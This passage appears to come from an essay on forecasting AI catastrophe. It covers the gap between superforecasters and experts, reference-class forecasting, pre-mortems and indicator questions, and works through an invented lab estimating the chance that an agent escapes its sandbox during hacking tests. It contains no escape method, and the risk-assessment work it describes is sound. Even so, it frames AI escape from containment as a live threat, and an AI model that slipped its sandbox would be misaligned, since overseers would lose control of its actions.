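The superforecasters' answers show the same thing. In one set of questions, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AI as capable as people existed by 2070. Their slow timelines therefore explain part of their disagreement with the experts, but a superforecaster who accepted fast timelines would usually still have given a figure well below the experts' 3%.

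Insiders can also understand how a system works without knowing how the world will respond to it. In *Can Executives Predict How Firm News Affects Stock Price?*, more than 650 American executives predicted how the stock market would react to their own companies' results after reading them. They got the direction wrong a third of the time. Whether humanity could contain a dangerous AI depends on governments, armies and computer networks, and an AI researcher may know less about those than a superforecaster who has spent years on geopolitical questions.

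In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions did not correlate significantly with their beliefs about extinction. This undermines Cowen's inference that people who missed a bankruptcy will also forecast humanity's future poorly, and equally any argument that AI company leaders should be trusted about safety because they have predicted test scores well. The tournament could have missed a modest correlation, because it had only 38 questions and the groups' scores were close together.

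### Four ways to improve an insider's forecast

Reference-class forecasting, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in the 1970s, starts with the outside view. The forecaster looks at how a group of similar past cases turned out, then adjusts that baseline only for specific evidence that the present case is different. British transport officials have used the method for large projects since 2004. Based on earlier overruns, their guidance was for planners to add 40% to a rail project's budget to have an even chance of staying within it.

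A pre-mortem helps a team find dangers that nobody has thought of. In the version popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the team imagines that its project has already failed badly. Everyone silently writes down reasons for the failure, then the group reads them out and deals with the most serious. Engineers who would look disloyal if they predicted failure can raise their concerns as part of the exercise, and can look clever for doing so. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people thought of more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. The extra reasons are not necessarily good, so somebody still has to check them.

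Anonymous staff forecasts can reveal doubts that employees would not express in a meeting. The company should ask for the probability of a precisely defined event rather than a yes or no. One of METR's complaints about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was that it did not do this. The company should collect the answers before people discuss them, and report project members separately from everyone else, because Google's project members were more optimistic than other employees. An outsider should hold the raw answers and send the results to the board, so that managers cannot quietly end the exercise when the results are bad.

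Indicator questions connect a distant forecast to something people can observe soon. A good one has an uncertain answer, and either answer would change what people think about the long-run risk. In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. Both groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years and disagreed mostly about what would follow.

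AI systems may soon make an outside view much easier to get. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. A laboratory could therefore use AI to get a second opinion on hundreds of questions a week. It would need to be careful when asking a model how dangerous that model or its successors are, because the answer, like Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report, would be hard to treat as independent.

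### An invented laboratory

Suppose an AI laboratory called Alder plans a year of hacking tests and wants to know the chance that an agent will reach the internet without permission. The engineers who built its sandbox say that three barriers would all have to fail, each with a 10% chance, which makes 0.1%. Alder's safety team starts instead from a shared record of incidents at other laboratories. It then uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by how much more common each piece of evidence is in years with an escape than in years without one:

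| Step | What Alder finds | Odds multiplied by | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference class | Agents escaped in 10 of 50 comparable years of testing | | 20% |
| Evidence for safety | Alder's sandbox cannot fetch software from outside, a feature half as common in years with an escape | 0.5 | 11% |
| Pre-mortem | An engineer points out that contractors' machines bypass one barrier, a flaw three times as common in years with an escape | 3 | 27% |
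| Anonymous forecasts | Staff who did not build the sandbox give a median of 15%, and Alder averages this with its own figure | | 21% |

The final 21% is rough, because averaging is a crude way to combine the two figures and the multiplications are valid only if the sandbox's design and the contractors' machines are separate pieces of evidence. But Alder's estimate would have to be too high by a factor of about 200 for the engineers' 0.1% to be right. The engineers had assumed that nothing could defeat all three barriers at once.

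Alder then chooses an indicator question, which is whether outside experts can get out of the sandbox within two weeks. It gives them a 70% chance of success if an agent would escape this year, and a 30% chance if not. Success would raise the estimated chance of an escape from 21% to about 38%, and failure would lower it to about 10%. Before the experts start, Alder's board decides to postpone the tests if the estimate exceeds 30%, whereas Thiokol's managers had no such rule about cold joints on the night before the Challenger launch.

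### Where these methods stop working

Alder has estimated the chance of an escape. To get the chance of extinction, it would have to multiply that estimate by the probability that an escape ends in extinction. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 50,000. If it is 1 in a billion, the chance is about 1 in 5 billion. Alder can't determine which probability to use from records of past escapes. Ord and colleagues had the same difficulty with flawed safety arguments.

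A different reference class would not solve this, because several are defensible and a forecaster can pick whichever supports the answer they already had. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of around 1 in 10,000 per century. People have often feared that a new technology would end the world, and none has, though nobody would be alive to make this comparison if one had. Someone more worried might look at what happened to other species when humans arrived. McCluskey found that many superforecasters compared the AI progress of 2022 with earlier waves of hype that came to nothing, a reasonable comparison that made their forecasts badly wrong.

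Markets also have trouble measuring extinction risk, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out by 2100 is worth nothing to its owner. A contract that pays $100 if humanity survives will pay in every case where anyone is alive to collect. Apart from interest, the first should trade near $0 and the second near $100, whether traders think the risk is one in a million or one in three.

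Rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts avoids this problem, but it rewards them for knowing what others think. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. They may have had better judgement in general, or they may have been closer to the average opinion. If the average opinion is wrong, a more accurate forecaster will earn less than one who shares the common mistake, and there will be no later result to use to correct the payment.
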